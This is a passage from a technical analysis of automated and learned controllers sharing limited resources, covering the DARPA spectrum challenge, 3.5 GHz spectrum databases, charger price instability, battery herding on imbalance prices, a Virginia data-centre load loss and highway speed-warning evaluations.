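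Sensing has also failed in the field. When Wi-Fi moved into the 5 GHz band, it interfered with the Terminal Doppler Weather Radars that detect wind shear and other dangerous weather. The radars were incumbents, meaning users with prior rights whom newcomers must not disturb. Yim, McKeever and Barcklow (2019), in *Incumbent Radio Systems in the DARPA SC2 Test Bed*, attribute the interference to Wi-Fi devices that did not properly sense the radars and share the band with them. These devices were automated controllers with fixed rules.

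### Negotiation in the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge from 2016 to 2019 to find out whether independently built radio networks could share a band without a central authority. More than 30 teams entered, according to MIT Technology Review's *DARPA is betting on AI* (2019). They had to build a radio in the first phase, make it exchange information with other teams' radios in the second, and add machine learning in the third. Ten teams reached the final in Los Angeles in October 2019.

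The challenge ran on an emulator called the Colosseum, so nothing went over the air. *Colosseum* (Bonati, Johari and colleagues, 2021) describes how users control 128 programmable radios, each connected to a partner radio inside the emulator. The partner radios pass the signals to a bank of processors, which filter them to imitate the path between each pair of users' radios, add up the results, and send each user's radio the mixture it would have received. The challenge used real radios, but software simulated the streets and distances, and other radios stood in for the incumbents. It was therefore more realistic than a pure simulation, but its results are not field results.

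Each match had five teams with ten radios each. A team earned points by delivering streams of data fast enough and with little enough delay. A separate channel carried messages between the teams in a common language. According to *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing* (Shea, 2020), a presentation by a leader of the winning team, the teams used this channel to report the frequencies they were using, the locations of their radios, and estimates of their own scores. They did not have to reveal their strategies or how their radios worked.

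### How the scoring rewarded restraint, until the final round

The scoring rule gave strong teams a reason to help weak ones. Embedded Intelligence Research's *Deep Learning Collaborative Radios* (2020), the final report of the third-placed team, Zylinium, explains how it worked. Every second, each team received an individual score sᵢ for the streams it was carrying successfully. Its match score was then

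- sᵢ, if all five teams were above a set threshold;
- the lowest of the five individual scores, if any team was below it.

Suppose the threshold is 50 and the teams score 90, 75, 70, 60 and 40. Each team gets 40 points. If the leading team gives up frequencies that earn it 20 points, and this raises the weakest team's score to 55, the leading team gets 70.

MarmotE, which placed second, based its strategy on this rule. In Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt team wins $1M in DARPA spectrum challenge finale* (2019), team member Miklos Maroti says its radios always helped the team with the lowest reported score. The radios pulled back when another team was below the threshold and used full power and all available spectrum when every team was above it.

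This strategy depends on the reports being true. A team could gain by reporting a low score so that the others would make room for it, and the challenge included some checks on the reports. However, a team above the threshold no longer had to report its true score, so its rivals could tell which teams needed help but not which team was ahead.

Only five teams remained in the final round, so all of them played in every match, and the ranking within each match decided the result. According to Zylinium's report, this removed the reason for restraint. A team that drowned out all the others would pull everyone down to the same score and the match would end in a draw, while a team that held back risked a lower rank. In the earlier rounds, such a draw would have left all five teams behind those playing in other matches.

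The teams adapted to the scoring. Shea lists "channels to jam" among the settings that the winning radio could change. Zylinium blames its third place mainly on realising too late how aggressive the other teams would be. The radios had the same side channel and could cooperate as well as before, so the change in behaviour came from the scoring.

### How the challenge protected incumbents

Some matches included an incumbent that only received, modelled on a satellite earth station 30 km away. It measured the combined interference from all the teams as

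P = 10 log₁₀ [ (1/N) Σ (Iₖ² + Qₖ²) ]

where Iₖ and Qₖ are the two components of a signal sample and N is the number of samples. The sum in the formula is the shared limit in its plainest form, and it does not identify which team caused a violation. In an example from Yim and colleagues, the incumbent reports every tenth of a second and averages a million samples each time. An average over that long can hide short bursts. A burst at 50 times the permitted power that lasts one millisecond, with silence around it, averages half the permitted power.

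If P rose above the threshold, the teams lost points and the incumbent switched to a stricter threshold. They stopped losing points only after P had stayed below the stricter threshold for a set time. A group that had gone slightly over the original threshold therefore had to cut back by more than the excess. Frequent reports over the side channel showed the teams how close they were to the threshold. A real earth station would not normally provide such reports.

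In other matches, a radar transmitted in a repeating pattern and did not announce its frequency. The teams had to work out the pattern and could transmit in the gaps. The emulator removed the radar's own signal to measure the teams' power. It counted violations only while the radar was transmitting, which made the task easier than protecting many real radars, which listen for echoes between their pulses.

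Little public evidence shows how often the teams disturbed incumbents. One of Shea's slides compares a match in which the radar was protected with one in which another team failed to protect it, but gives no figures. Zylinium claims "flawless co-existence" with both kinds of incumbent, but only for its own radio. The limit applied to the teams' combined interference, so one careful team could not ensure that all five together stayed within it.

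DARPA (2019) announced the results without a count of violations, but mentioned that the final round included older radio systems sensitive to interference. If a violation took the same number of points from all five teams, it would not have changed their ranking, which was what counted in that round.

### What the winners relied on

GatorWings, from the University of Florida, beat MarmotE by one point and won $2 million. According to RCR Wireless News' *DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge*, DARPA's programme manager, Paul Tilghman, said the competitors had fitted 3.5 times as many signals into the spectrum as static or coarse sharing allows. This is the organiser's summary of emulator results, so it does not establish how much capacity a real band would gain.

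Individual links were often unreliable. *Deep Learning for Frame Error Prediction using a DARPA Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* (Jameel, Mohamed and colleagues, 2020) presents data from the researchers' own radios in the challenge's last two practice events. In the matches they selected, 33% of the data frames in one event and 27% in the other arrived too damaged to decode. Either interference or a weak signal can cause such damage.

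DARPA credits GatorWings' victory to reinforcement learning. Boyarski and Leshem (2021), in *Medium Access Control protocol for Collaborative Spectrum Learning in Wireless Networks*, likewise report that the team used a reinforcement learning algorithm with a neural network. Shea's account suggests that learning played a smaller part. The team had to fit more than 100 data streams into 400 combinations of channel and time slot, which allows about 100⁴⁰⁰ schedules. No learning algorithm could handle that as a single problem, so the team split it into three:

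1. Choose which channels to use.
2. Decide how many data streams those channels can carry.
3. Assign the streams to channels and time slots.

GatorWings used learning only for the first step, and also had hand-written rules for it. In the last few weeks of the challenge, the other teams changed their strategies too quickly for the learned algorithm to keep up, so GatorWings switched to the hand-written rules. The radio that won the final therefore probably did not use a learned policy to choose its channels. The problem was an extreme form of non-stationarity, because engineers were rewriting the other controllers between matches. Shea also mentions a shortage of training data and the lack of a cheaper simulator.

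Zylinium's report has "Deep Learning" in its title but describes a strategy of hand-written rules and optimisation. MarmotE's policy of helping the weakest team is also a simple rule, whatever methods the rest of its radio used. The evidence from the top three teams is therefore mostly about automated negotiation rather than learning.

According to Boyarski and Leshem, the teams GatorWings and Zylinium both used an elected leader. The radios in a network choose one radio to collect information and make decisions for the rest. Zylinium's central program narrowed the options, and each radio chose among those that remained. The leader could exchange messages with other teams but had no authority over them. Boyarski and Leshem warn that collecting the information takes up capacity, that the method scales badly, and that a network can lose its leader through jamming or movement.

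### Assignment by database in the 3.5 GHz band

The Citizens Broadband Radio Service covers 3,550 to 3,700 MHz in the United States. Incumbents, including military radars, have first priority, followed by companies that bought licences at auction, and then everyone else. Databases called Spectrum Access Systems control who may transmit.

A transmitter registers its location and technical details with a database and requests permission to use a frequency. The database returns a grant that sets a frequency range and a maximum power, and the transmitter must keep renewing its permission. As with an operating envelope on an electricity network, each device can check by itself whether it is within its limit.

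The database estimates the gᵢ that a transmitter cannot measure, using the recorded locations and a model of how radio waves spread. For naval radar, it also relies on coastal sensors that detect the radar's signal when a ship is nearby. US rules require the database to suspend the transmitters concerned or move them to other frequencies within 300 seconds of such a detection.

The database can protect the radar without switching off every transmitter in the area. Suppose the radar can tolerate 10 units of interference, and the database calculates that five transmitters on its frequency contribute 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 units. It adds the contributions, starting with the smallest, until the next one would push the total above 10. It keeps the first three transmitters, which contribute 6 units in total, and moves the other two. If the model underestimates every contribution by 3 decibels, the real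 values are twice as high, and the remaining three contribute 12 units. The interference then exceeds the radar's limit even though all three transmitters comply with their grants, just as a power line can overload while every house stays within its envelope.

Assignment is slower than negotiation. According to Shea, decisions took seconds in the DARPA challenge, but the time scale is one day in the 3.5 GHz band, where channels also have a fixed width of 10 MHz. The daily cycle applies to the general division of the band, while orders to protect a radar are much faster. Assignment through a database also needs central infrastructure, which DARPA wanted the radios in its challenge to do without.

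The automated control deployed in the 3.5 GHz band does not learn, although its sensors could use machine learning. *Spectrum Sharing at 3.5 GHz*, by Caromi, Hale and colleagues, lists machine-learning methods for detecting and classifying radar signals among the work of NIST, the US standards institute. Such a detector would alert the database when to act but would not decide which transmitters must move.

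The official evidence on radar protection is mainly about procedures. NIST developed a reference model for protecting federal incumbents, and the regulator used it to test and certify the commercial databases. Certification can show that a database calculates the right list of transmitters to move in a test case, but not that the propagation model is right for a particular stretch of coast or that every transmitter is where its owner registered it.

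A draft test plan from NASCTN, a US government test network for spectrum and communications, proposes taking sensor measurements in the band to study how effectively commercial users and Defense Department systems share it and to track changes over time. The plan contains no findings on whether interference has reached naval radars. Neither the plan nor the certification tests show whether the database has kept interference at sea within the limit.

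### Learned control inside one operator's network

A mobile phone operator usually has exclusive rights to its frequencies, but it uses the same ones in many neighbouring cells, so its own base stations interfere with one another. The operator gains from a stronger signal in one cell but loses from the interference this causes in the next, so it has a reason to reduce the total harm. In the final round of DARPA's challenge, by contrast, a team's interference harmed its rivals.

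Three kinds of setting matter most. Antenna tilt determines where the signal goes. From a 30-metre mast, a beam tilted 6 degrees below the horizontal meets flat ground about 285 metres away, and one tilted 4 degrees meets it about 430 metres away, which may be in the next cell. Transmission power affects the signal in both the antenna's own cell and the next one. Link settings determine, among other things, how densely the base station packs data into the signal. Denser packing sends data faster but fails more easily under interference.

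Ericsson's *Bringing reinforcement learning solutions to action in telecom networks* explains that learning is attractive because operators lack a good enough model of traffic, movement and the spread of signals through a city, and because the best setting for each cell depends on its neighbours. Controllers of link settings and spectrum use must act in less than 100 milliseconds, while those that manage the network as a whole have more time.

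Ericsson reports two deployments of learned controllers in live networks. Users' download speeds rose by 12% in one operator's network, and the cells' transmit power fell by 20% in another. Engineers first trained both controllers in simulators and emulators.

These are field results of learned control, but they come from the supplier, Ericsson, which does not describe the previous controllers or report what happened to users at the edges of cells. A 20% cut in power is only about 1 decibel, so it would have little effect on interference in neighbouring cells. Because the two gains come from different networks, they do not show that a controller can achieve both at once.

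### When two control applications conflict

Operators have traditionally bought a base station and its control software together. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group, is standardising interfaces that let them add control applications from other companies. Bonati and colleagues tested this arrangement on the Colosseum wireless network emulator with four base stations and 40 users. An operator could buy one application to save energy and another to improve coverage, each of which works well alone.

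This example, with invented figures, shows how two such applications could conflict. The energy application halves a cell's power when the cell's load is below 30% and restores it when the load is higher. The coverage application raises the antenna beam from 6 to 4 degrees below the horizontal when more than 5% of phones report a weak signal, and lowers it again when fewer than 2% do.

1. Late in the evening, the load falls to 25%, so the energy application halves the power.
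2. The share of phones with a weak signal rises from 3% to 8%, so the coverage application raises the beam.
3. The beam now reaches into the next cell. Some phones there switch to this one, which brings its load to 35%, and the energy application restores full power.
4. Full power and a raised beam together cause more interference in the next cell than there was at the start.
5. Only 1% of phones now report a weak signal, so the coverage application lowers the beam. The phones near the border switch back, the load returns to 25%, and the cycle begins again.

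The conflict comes from the two applications' combined effect on the phones. One application changes only the power and the other only the tilt, so a rule that only one application may control each setting would not prevent it. An action mask or safety guard that checks each setting separately would not intervene either, because every command is within the permitted range.

The operator could make both applications wait ten minutes after any change, which would slow the cycle but not end it. The operator could also give one application priority, for example by letting the coverage application block any power cut that would leave more than 5% of phones with a weak signal. This would stop the cycle at the first step, but the cell would save no energy that evening, and the application would need a model of the cell to predict the effect of a cut. A third option is a coordinating program that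 chooses power and tilt together, though someone would then have to decide how much coverage to give up for each kilowatt-hour saved.

Ericsson calls resolving such conflicts one of the key challenges and suggests that control loops may need to coordinate in a hierarchy. It is also exploring methods that train the controllers together, including QMIX and COMA. QMIX learns a value for each controller's actions and combines these into a value for the group, so that a higher value for one controller never lowers the group's. COMA addresses the credit assignment problem by estimating how the result would have differed if one controller had acted differently while the others' actions stayed the same.

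Ericsson gives no measurements of how well any of these remedies resolves a conflict. It lists several unsolved problems, including controllers that act at different intervals and rewards on different scales. Joint training is even harder when the applications come from separate suppliers, because the suppliers would have to let a common program train their policies or at least share data about them. Testing the applications together before deployment requires less cooperation, but an operator with ten applications would have to test 45 pairs, and some conflicts may appear only when three or more applications run at once.

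### Learned sharing on recorded signals

After the 2019 final, RCR Wireless News reported plans for the teams' decision programs to manage standard 5G radios in tests in Salt Lake City the following year. In October 2026, *Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing* was still testing learned sharing between independent radars on recorded and simulated signals. The radars share a 100 MHz band, exchange no messages, and each choose a frequency and bandwidth for every pulse.

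The study compares three learning algorithms with sense-and-avoid, a fixed rule that picks the widest gap in the latest snapshot of the band. The table gives results for one set of recordings from a campus building, first with one radar and then with three radars that all use the same method. Higher reward and smaller colliding bandwidth are better.

| Method | Reward, one radar | Reward, three radars | Colliding bandwidth, one radar | Colliding bandwidth, three radars |
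|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense-and-avoid | 0.05 | −7.35 | 0.27 | 14.93 |
| PPO (learned) | −0.97 | −0.73 | 2.08 | 1.56 |
| DQN (learned) | −0.55 | −2.07 | 1.00 | 4.18 |
| M-FOS (learned, the study's own method) | −0.49 | −0.49 | 1.04 | 1.06 |

The fixed rule was the best method for one radar and by far the worst for three. Each radar transmits for only a twentieth of the time, so a snapshot usually shows another radar's frequencies as free, although the study counts them as taken until that radar's next pulse. The rule keeps no record of which radar used them, but a learned policy can pick up the pattern over time. An engineer who tested each controller with only one radar would therefore have chosen the wrong one for a shared band.

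M-FOS avoided collisions partly by using very little spectrum. With three radars, each used about 10 MHz, the smallest bandwidth allowed, which left around 70 MHz of the band for others. However, using so little bandwidth makes it harder for a radar to distinguish objects that are close together.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. In three of the other four comparisons, the rewards appear to be on two different scales, because some groups with fewer collisions have much worse rewards than groups with more. The collision figures don't have this problem, and they support the same conclusion about sense-and-avoid. In a separate test with five radars that used different methods, a radar that kept one randomly chosen frequency did better than DQN in two of three settings and better than PPO in one.

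The study also leaves out the need to protect receivers that a radar cannot detect, which is what makes interference hard to control. Every radar observes the whole band, and any overlap in frequency counts as a collision, however far apart the radars are. No receiver is silent or hidden behind a hill.

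## What happens when many controllers react to the same signal

Controllers that share a limit often react to the same signal, such as a price, the start of a cheap tariff at a fixed hour, or the voltage on a line. If they all react at once, their combined response can be far too large even when each response is reasonable by itself. This happened in tests when three radars all moved into the widest gap in a band, and in a simulation when separately trained batteries pushed a line below its voltage limit. Power plants, batteries and data centres have also overreacted together in the field, mostly under fixed rules.

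### When a price overshoots

In the charger example, a price brought twenty cars down to the 60 kW that the transformer could spare. Each charger draws 7 − λ kW at a price of λ. After each round, the price changes by the step size η times the excess E, the number of kilowatts above 60. Each of the N chargers then draws ηE less, so the next excess is

E_next = (1 − Nη) × E

It shrinks only if 1 − Nη lies between −1 and 1, which requires

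0 < η < 2/N

The highest safe step is therefore 0.1 for 20 chargers and 0.05 for 40. The table shows what a step of 0.06 does to each group if the cars start 4 kW above the limit.

| Updates so far | 20 chargers, total draw (kW) | 40 chargers, total draw (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| 1 | 59.2 | 54.4 |
| 2 | 60.2 | 67.8 |
| 3 | 60.0 | 49.0 |
| 4 | 60.0 | 75.4 |
| 5 | 60.0 | 38.5 |

With 40 chargers, each correction is 2.4 times the error it was meant to remove, so it leaves an error 1.4 times as large in the opposite direction. After four updates the transformer carries 115 kW, including the houses. The swing stops growing only when the chargers reach their power limits, and from the eighth update their combined load alternates between about 120 kW and zero.

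At a step of 0.06, the street is stable with 33 chargers and unstable with 34, so one household buying an electric car could destabilize it without any change to the software. The number of chargers matters only because it determines the group's combined response to the price. Twenty chargers that each responded twice as strongly would swing just as widely as forty.

### Delay and identical software

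Suppose the chargers act on the previous round's price because the latest one hasn't reached them yet. The excess then follows

E_next = E − Nη × E_previous

and settles only if Nη is below 1, which halves the highest safe step. The twenty chargers that settled at a step of 0.06 now have Nη = 1.2, and their swing grows by about 10% a round. With a delay of two rounds, Nη has to stay below about 0.62. The price keeps rising in response to an excess that the chargers are already about to remove, so by the time they have reacted to all of it, they have cut too much.

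Identical software can prevent a group of controllers from settling. Many controllers switch equipment on or off instead of adjusting it gradually. Suppose each of 40 chargers draws 7 kW when the price is below its threshold and nothing otherwise. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 7, the group draws about 40 × (7 − λ) kW at price λ, just as the gradual chargers do. But if the manufacturer set every threshold to 4, the group draws 280 kW at a price of 3.99 and nothing at 4.01, so no step size can make it settle at 60 kW.

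A shared learned policy carries the same risk. Identical programs can also stop together, as a fleet of robotaxis has done.

### Cars that start charging at the same minute

A tariff that becomes cheaper at a fixed time can signal thousands of car chargers at once. Britain's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, in force since 30 June 2022, address this by requiring each charger to wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts or changes its power. Chargers must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum can be changed remotely.

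The same regulations can also cause chargers to start together. New chargers are set by default to charge outside the weekday peaks of 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. If a million 7 kW chargers all started at 10 p.m., demand would jump by 7,000 MW. If delays spread those starts evenly over ten minutes, demand would rise by about 12 MW a second, which would give power stations time to respond.

The delay helps a local transformer much less. If all twenty cars on the street are due to start at 10 p.m., about two start each minute, and by 10:10 the transformer carries the same 180 kW as it would without the delay. Owners can also cancel the delay, and it does not apply to a charger providing a fast response service to the grid.

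The rule is a precaution, so it does not show that synchronised charging has caused a breach. Each charger sets its delay just by drawing a random number, which involves no learning.

### Batteries and generators that follow the imbalance price

Electricity generation and consumption must match at every moment. In Europe, each company that trades electricity submits a schedule and settles any deviation from it at an imbalance price, usually for each quarter-hour. The Dutch grid operator TenneT publishes these prices in real time. According to TenneT's *Balancing markets*, a company may deliberately deviate from its schedule if this helps the system, a practice called passive balancing, and it earns money when the deviation helps.

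The Belgian grid operator, Elia, switched to a single imbalance price on 1 January 2012. By the middle of that year, the owners of small combined heat and power plants in greenhouses had started to adjust their output to the price. *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information* (Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb, 2026) puts the resulting support for the grid at up to 200 MW. Elia had not intended this, but found it useful and changed its contracts so that larger companies could join. It allows only companies with physical equipment to take part, and can order them back to their schedules.

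The Netherlands has had more trouble. ACM's *Codewijzigingsvoorstel beperking regelsnelheid passief meeregelen*, a proposal to change the Dutch grid rules, says that a growing number of very fast units react to the published imbalance. This makes the system flip quickly between surplus and shortage, with swings large enough to affect the frequency of the European grid, which dozens of countries share. The proposal would limit how fast such units change their output.

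A calculation shows why speed matters. Suppose the country is 100 MW short, and 300 MW of batteries follow published figures that are two minutes old. For simplicity, assume TenneT does nothing.

- If the batteries respond at once, the shortage becomes a surplus of 200 MW, and they don't find out for two minutes.
- If together they can add only 30 MW a minute, they end the shortage after 3 minutes and 20 seconds. They continue for another two minutes before the news reaches them, so they overshoot by 60 MW.

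If the speed at which the batteries change power is limited, the overshoot is that speed multiplied by the delay, until the batteries reach full power. Here, 30 MW per minute over a two-minute delay gives an overshoot of 60 MW. A five-minute delay would raise it to 150 MW.

TenneT nevertheless lengthened its publication delay from two to five minutes for a time, according to the energy company Spectral. The calculation suggests that a longer delay makes the swings worse if batteries keep following the figures. It can help if enough owners stop following the figures because they are out of date, since the combined response then gets smaller.

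Dutch pricing also penalises the swings. TenneT's *Balance delta* describes four "regulation states" for each quarter-hour. In state 2, TenneT has had to correct in both directions, and two prices can apply. Companies that are short pay the price of extra generation, while those with a surplus settle at the price for reducing generation. A battery owner who tried to help may lose money, and learns this only after the battery has acted.

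*Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues, 2026) simulated what would happen in Belgium if more batteries followed the price. The simulation replayed 2023 market data minute by minute and added batteries that charged below one price and discharged above another. These thresholds depended on how much risk each battery's owner accepted, and the batteries received each price two minutes late.

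Adding the first 200 MW of batteries cut the cost of balancing the grid by about 12.5%. Adding more raised the cost, and from 450 MW it was higher than with no added batteries, because Elia had to pay for reserves to correct the overshoots. The batteries still made a profit at that point, although less per megawatt, so their owners had no financial reason to stop.

The swings also largely disappeared from the quarter-hour averages. A surplus of 100 MW for half the period and a shortage of 100 MW for the other half average to zero, although the grid had to cope with both. Companies' bills are based on that average, so they can fail to reflect large swings within the quarter-hour.

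The simulated batteries followed fixed thresholds. Programs that only compare a price with a threshold could also have produced the Belgian and Dutch field cases, so those cases are not evidence about learned policies.

### Data centres that left the grid together

On 10 July 2024, at about 7 p.m., the grid lost roughly 1,500 MW of data-centre load in Virginia. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, traces the loss in its *Incident Review* to two sets of automatic equipment that each worked as designed.

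In the first case, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230 kV power line and caused a short circuit, and the line's protection switched the line off. Such faults are often temporary, so the equipment at each end tried three times to switch the line back on. This fault was permanent, so switching the line on caused another short circuit each time. Both ends made their first attempt at the same moment and their later attempts at different times, so the area had six short circuits in 82 seconds, including the original. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but the voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

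The second was inside the data centres. Their batteries can easily bridge one short dip, but many sites also count dips and, typically after three within a minute, switch to backup supply until someone reconnects them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load then disconnected from the grid and did not return for hours.

With less power flowing, the voltage rose to 7% above nominal, and operators had to switch off voltage-supporting equipment to return it to normal. The frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and returned to 60 Hz in about four minutes. NERC did not consider voltage and frequency rises of that size a threat to reliability, but the losses have grown. The grid operator PJM, whose area includes Virginia, lists another loss of about 1,500 MW on 17 February 2025 and one of about 3,800 MW on 22 July 2026, its largest so far.

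The 2026 event had a second stage. Part of a power line broke loose at 7:56 a.m., and 2,970 MW of data-centre load moved to backup power. That raised the voltage, which about a minute later caused another 1,099 MW to leave the grid. Together these exceed the 3,800 MW total, presumably because some load had already returned. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives a peak frequency of 60.092 Hz. PJM brought generation back into balance within nine minutes, and the data centres returned within half an hour.

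These controllers do not learn. The counters protect expensive equipment, and a single data centre that disconnected after three voltage dips would hardly affect the grid. The danger arises because data centres use the same setting in an area where the two main groups of them can together draw more than 6,000 MW.

In July 2026 the US energy regulator ordered NERC to submit its first standards for computational loads such as data centres by the end of the year. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM both submitted proposals in November. PJM says the first phase of the rules will not specify how severe a disturbance a data centre must tolerate, and it expects that requirement in 2027.

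### Traffic that swings between two routes

Road signs can produce the same kind of overshoot. Suppose an expressway has 500 more cars an hour than it can carry, and a parallel road has room for those 500. If the signs divert 1,500, the parallel road jams and the expressway clears, so the system sends drivers back. There is also a delay, because detectors register the effect only once drivers have reached the other road.

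*ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (Castro and Barbour, 2025), the Tennessee transport department's report on Interstate 24, describes the earlier Integrated Motorist Information System. This $35 million project was meant to balance traffic among the Long Island Expressway, parallel parkways and nearby streets that had traffic lights. Traffic swung between the routes so severely that engineers had to correct the problem before they could evaluate the system. The report gives no figure for the size of the swings.

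The report warns that the swings can repeat in less than two minutes. Few drivers could complete a detour and return in that time, so swings this fast are probably mostly in the advice rather than the traffic. Its concern is that a control-room operator could receive one recommendation and then its opposite two minutes later.

The Long Island system grew out of a law passed in 1978, long before anyone used learned controllers on roads. Tennessee's newer system can also recommend diversions, but its evaluation left out that function because of construction delays, so it is unknown whether the system would avoid the swing.

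### The 100-car trial on Interstate 24

Traffic speeds also swing without signs or prices. If each driver brakes 5% harder than the driver in front, a slowdown of 2 mph becomes almost 9 mph after 30 cars and 37 mph after 60. Drivers far behind stop with no visible cause, and the wave of stopped cars travels backwards along the road.

A car that slows by less than the car in front has the opposite effect. *Control of multi-agent systems*, a review of the field, describes tests with cars driving around a ring. In one test, a wave formed and became stable after about 90 seconds, with every car braking and accelerating in turn. The wave soon disappeared when one car switched to automatic speed control, with a person still steering, and came back when the driver took over again.

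In November 2022, researchers tested this idea with 100 cars in morning traffic near Nashville. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) calls it the largest experiment with automated vehicles on an open highway up to then. Some cars ran policies trained by reinforcement learning, and others ran controllers with hand-written rules.

*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes a Toyota RAV4 whose controller used the measurements normally available to adaptive cruise control, the system that keeps a set distance from the car ahead. 276 cameras recorded the path of every vehicle along part of the road. The controlled car reduced the variance of speeds by around 50% for up to 600 metres behind it.

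Variance is a squared quantity, so halving it reduces the typical deviation from the average speed by about 29%. The figure shows that one car can calm the traffic behind it on a real highway. The result comes from a hand-written rule, not the learned policies, and it does not measure the combined effect of all 100 cars.

The smoothing takes up road space. If the car ahead drives 10 mph slower for ten seconds, a car that keeps its speed gets 45 metres closer, and one that slows by half as much gets 22 metres closer. The controller therefore has to leave a larger gap beforehand, and other drivers may move into it. Once the gap shrinks to the minimum safe distance, the car must brake like any other, whatever its policy outputs. Each car can check that minimum with its own sensors, unlike the limit on a transformer.

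The cars could damp the wave because each responded to the vehicle ahead and passed on a smaller disturbance than it received. The forty chargers all respond to one price, and together they pass on a disturbance 1.4 times as large as the one they receive.

### What the remedies cost

Random delay is the simplest remedy because it needs no communication. It can smooth a sudden jump in load, but only helps if the grid can carry the final load. It is also unsuitable for equipment that must act within seconds, which is presumably why Britain exempts chargers that provide a fast response.

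Slower response restores stability but prolongs the overload. With a step of 0.03, the forty chargers settle as quickly as twenty did at 0.06. But on an evening when only ten are plugged in, 70% of any excess remains after each update, and a sixth remains after five. The Dutch speed limit has a similar drawback. A battery that must change its power slowly in normal conditions must also do so when a power station fails, unless the rules make an exception.

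A central program that coordinates the chargers can count them and adjust the step as cars come and go. *Predicting and Publishing Accurate Imbalance Prices Using MCTS* (2024) proposes forecasting how batteries will react to an imbalance price before publishing it. In its simulation, learned controllers represent the batteries. The method made published prices 20.4% more accurate than those from Belgium's current method under ideal conditions, and 12.8% more accurate under more realistic ones. Greater accuracy does not guarantee stability, however, and the operator would need to update the forecast as owners changed their software.

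A national price also doesn't reflect conditions on the local network. If a surplus makes electricity cheap across the country, all twenty chargers on the street can help absorb it by charging at full power, but together they overload their transformer. CE Delft's *LS-netcongestie door kortetermijnmarktprikkels* (2025) examines ways to prevent this in the Netherlands, including spreading the response geographically and restricting it in certain places or at certain times. Both measures require someone to know where the equipment is, and some owners would earn less because of their location.

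Varying the software spreads out a response that identical settings would synchronise. In Virginia in 2024, no more than four of the six dips fell within any one minute, so a data centre whose counter was set to five would have stayed on the grid. If the settings had ranged from three to six, the load would have disconnected in smaller steps, and some of it would have stayed connected. But the sites with the most sensitive settings would always disconnect first, and operators would have to model many kinds of behaviour. Variety also doesn't help if the combined response is still too strong, as with the forty chargers whose thresholds are evenly spread.

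A common standard can reduce the variety in how controllers respond. NERC is drafting a minimum ride-through requirement for data centres, which should keep them connected during ordinary faults such as those of 2024 and 2026. But if every owner sets the equipment to exactly that minimum, a slightly worse fault could disconnect all the data centres at once.

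## How anyone knows whether the limit was kept

An overload or a missed warning is recorded only if an instrument detects it. The speed signs near Nashville show how much the instruments matter. Sixty radar units supply data to the program that sets the signs, and roadside cameras track individual vehicles along about four miles of the same road. The radar and camera data lead to different conclusions about how well the signs work, and crash databases also differ from one another.

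### Warnings judged by radar and by camera

The signs are meant to slow drivers before they reach a queue. To test this, Zhang and colleagues traced imaginary cars through the recorded traffic, one every 15 seconds in each lane. If a car drops below 30 mph between two signs, the first of the two should have shown 30 mph, the lowest speed available, as the car passed it. If it did, the warning was successful, and if it showed anything higher, the driver missed a warning. A warning is false if the sign shows 30 mph and the car then stays above 40 mph all the way to the next sign. The two rates are

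successful warning rate = successful warnings ÷ situations that called for a warning

false warning rate = false warnings ÷ all warnings shown

A sign stuck at 30 mph would have a successful warning rate of 100%, so neither rate means much without the other. The successful warning rate is also strict, because a sign showing 40 mph ahead of traffic moving at 28 mph counts as a miss, just as one showing 70 mph would.

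The test covered seven westbound signs between 6 and 10 a.m. on 15 weekdays in June 2024.

| Program | Speeds the program received | Speeds used to judge it | Successful warnings | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Radar | Radar | 98.0% | 8.0% |
| Learned | Radar | Cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Rule-based | Radar | Cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Learned | Cameras, average of all lanes | Cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |
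| Learned | Cameras, each lane separately | Cameras | 96.1% | 1.6% |

The first two rows describe the same signs on the same mornings. The program receives radar speeds averaged across all lanes and over 90 seconds, while the camera data give a speed for each lane every four seconds and every 0.02 miles. Suppose a wave of braking slows traffic to 15 mph for 20 seconds, and cars move at 50 mph for the other 70 seconds. The 90-second average is 42 mph. If the sign shows 50 mph, the radar data show no need for a warning, but the camera data show that one was missed. If the sign shows 30 mph, the warning counts as false in the radar data but successful in the camera data.

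Averaging therefore explains why testing against the radar overstated both the program's successful warnings and its false ones. A wave that the radar smooths away is missing from both the program's input and the test. Some of the gap may instead come from the approximate method the researchers used to calculate the radar-based rates.

When checked against the cameras, the learned program missed 11.4% of the situations that called for a warning, and the rule-based program missed 25.6%. This is good evidence that the learned program warns drivers better, though only for one stretch of road in the morning rush. The rule-based program ran without controlling the signs, so the comparison used traffic that the learned program's signs may have influenced.

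The last two rows are calculated from recorded data and suggest that the sensors cause many of the remaining misses. Using camera speeds averaged across the lanes cut the learned program's misses from 11.4% to 6.0%, with no change to the policy.

Response times have a similar weakness. When unusual congestion formed, such as a queue behind a crash, the learned program lowered the speeds on the signs in less than a minute, on average. The rule-based program took 2.15 minutes, and the control room's record appeared after more than nine. But the researchers identified the start of each event by eye from radar data, so these times are measured from when the congestion showed up on the radar, which may be some time after the crash. The comparison between the two programs is still fair because both depend on the same radar.

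### Where the 26% fall in crashes comes from

Zhang and colleagues also report that the signs reduced the crash rate by 26%. They compared the year before the signs went live on 20 June 2023 with the year after. A sign counts as active when it shows less than its maximum speed. For the earlier year, they ran old radar data through the control program to work out when a sign would have been active.

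| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest sign active, or would have been | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Nearest sign inactive, or would have been | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Sum of the two | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

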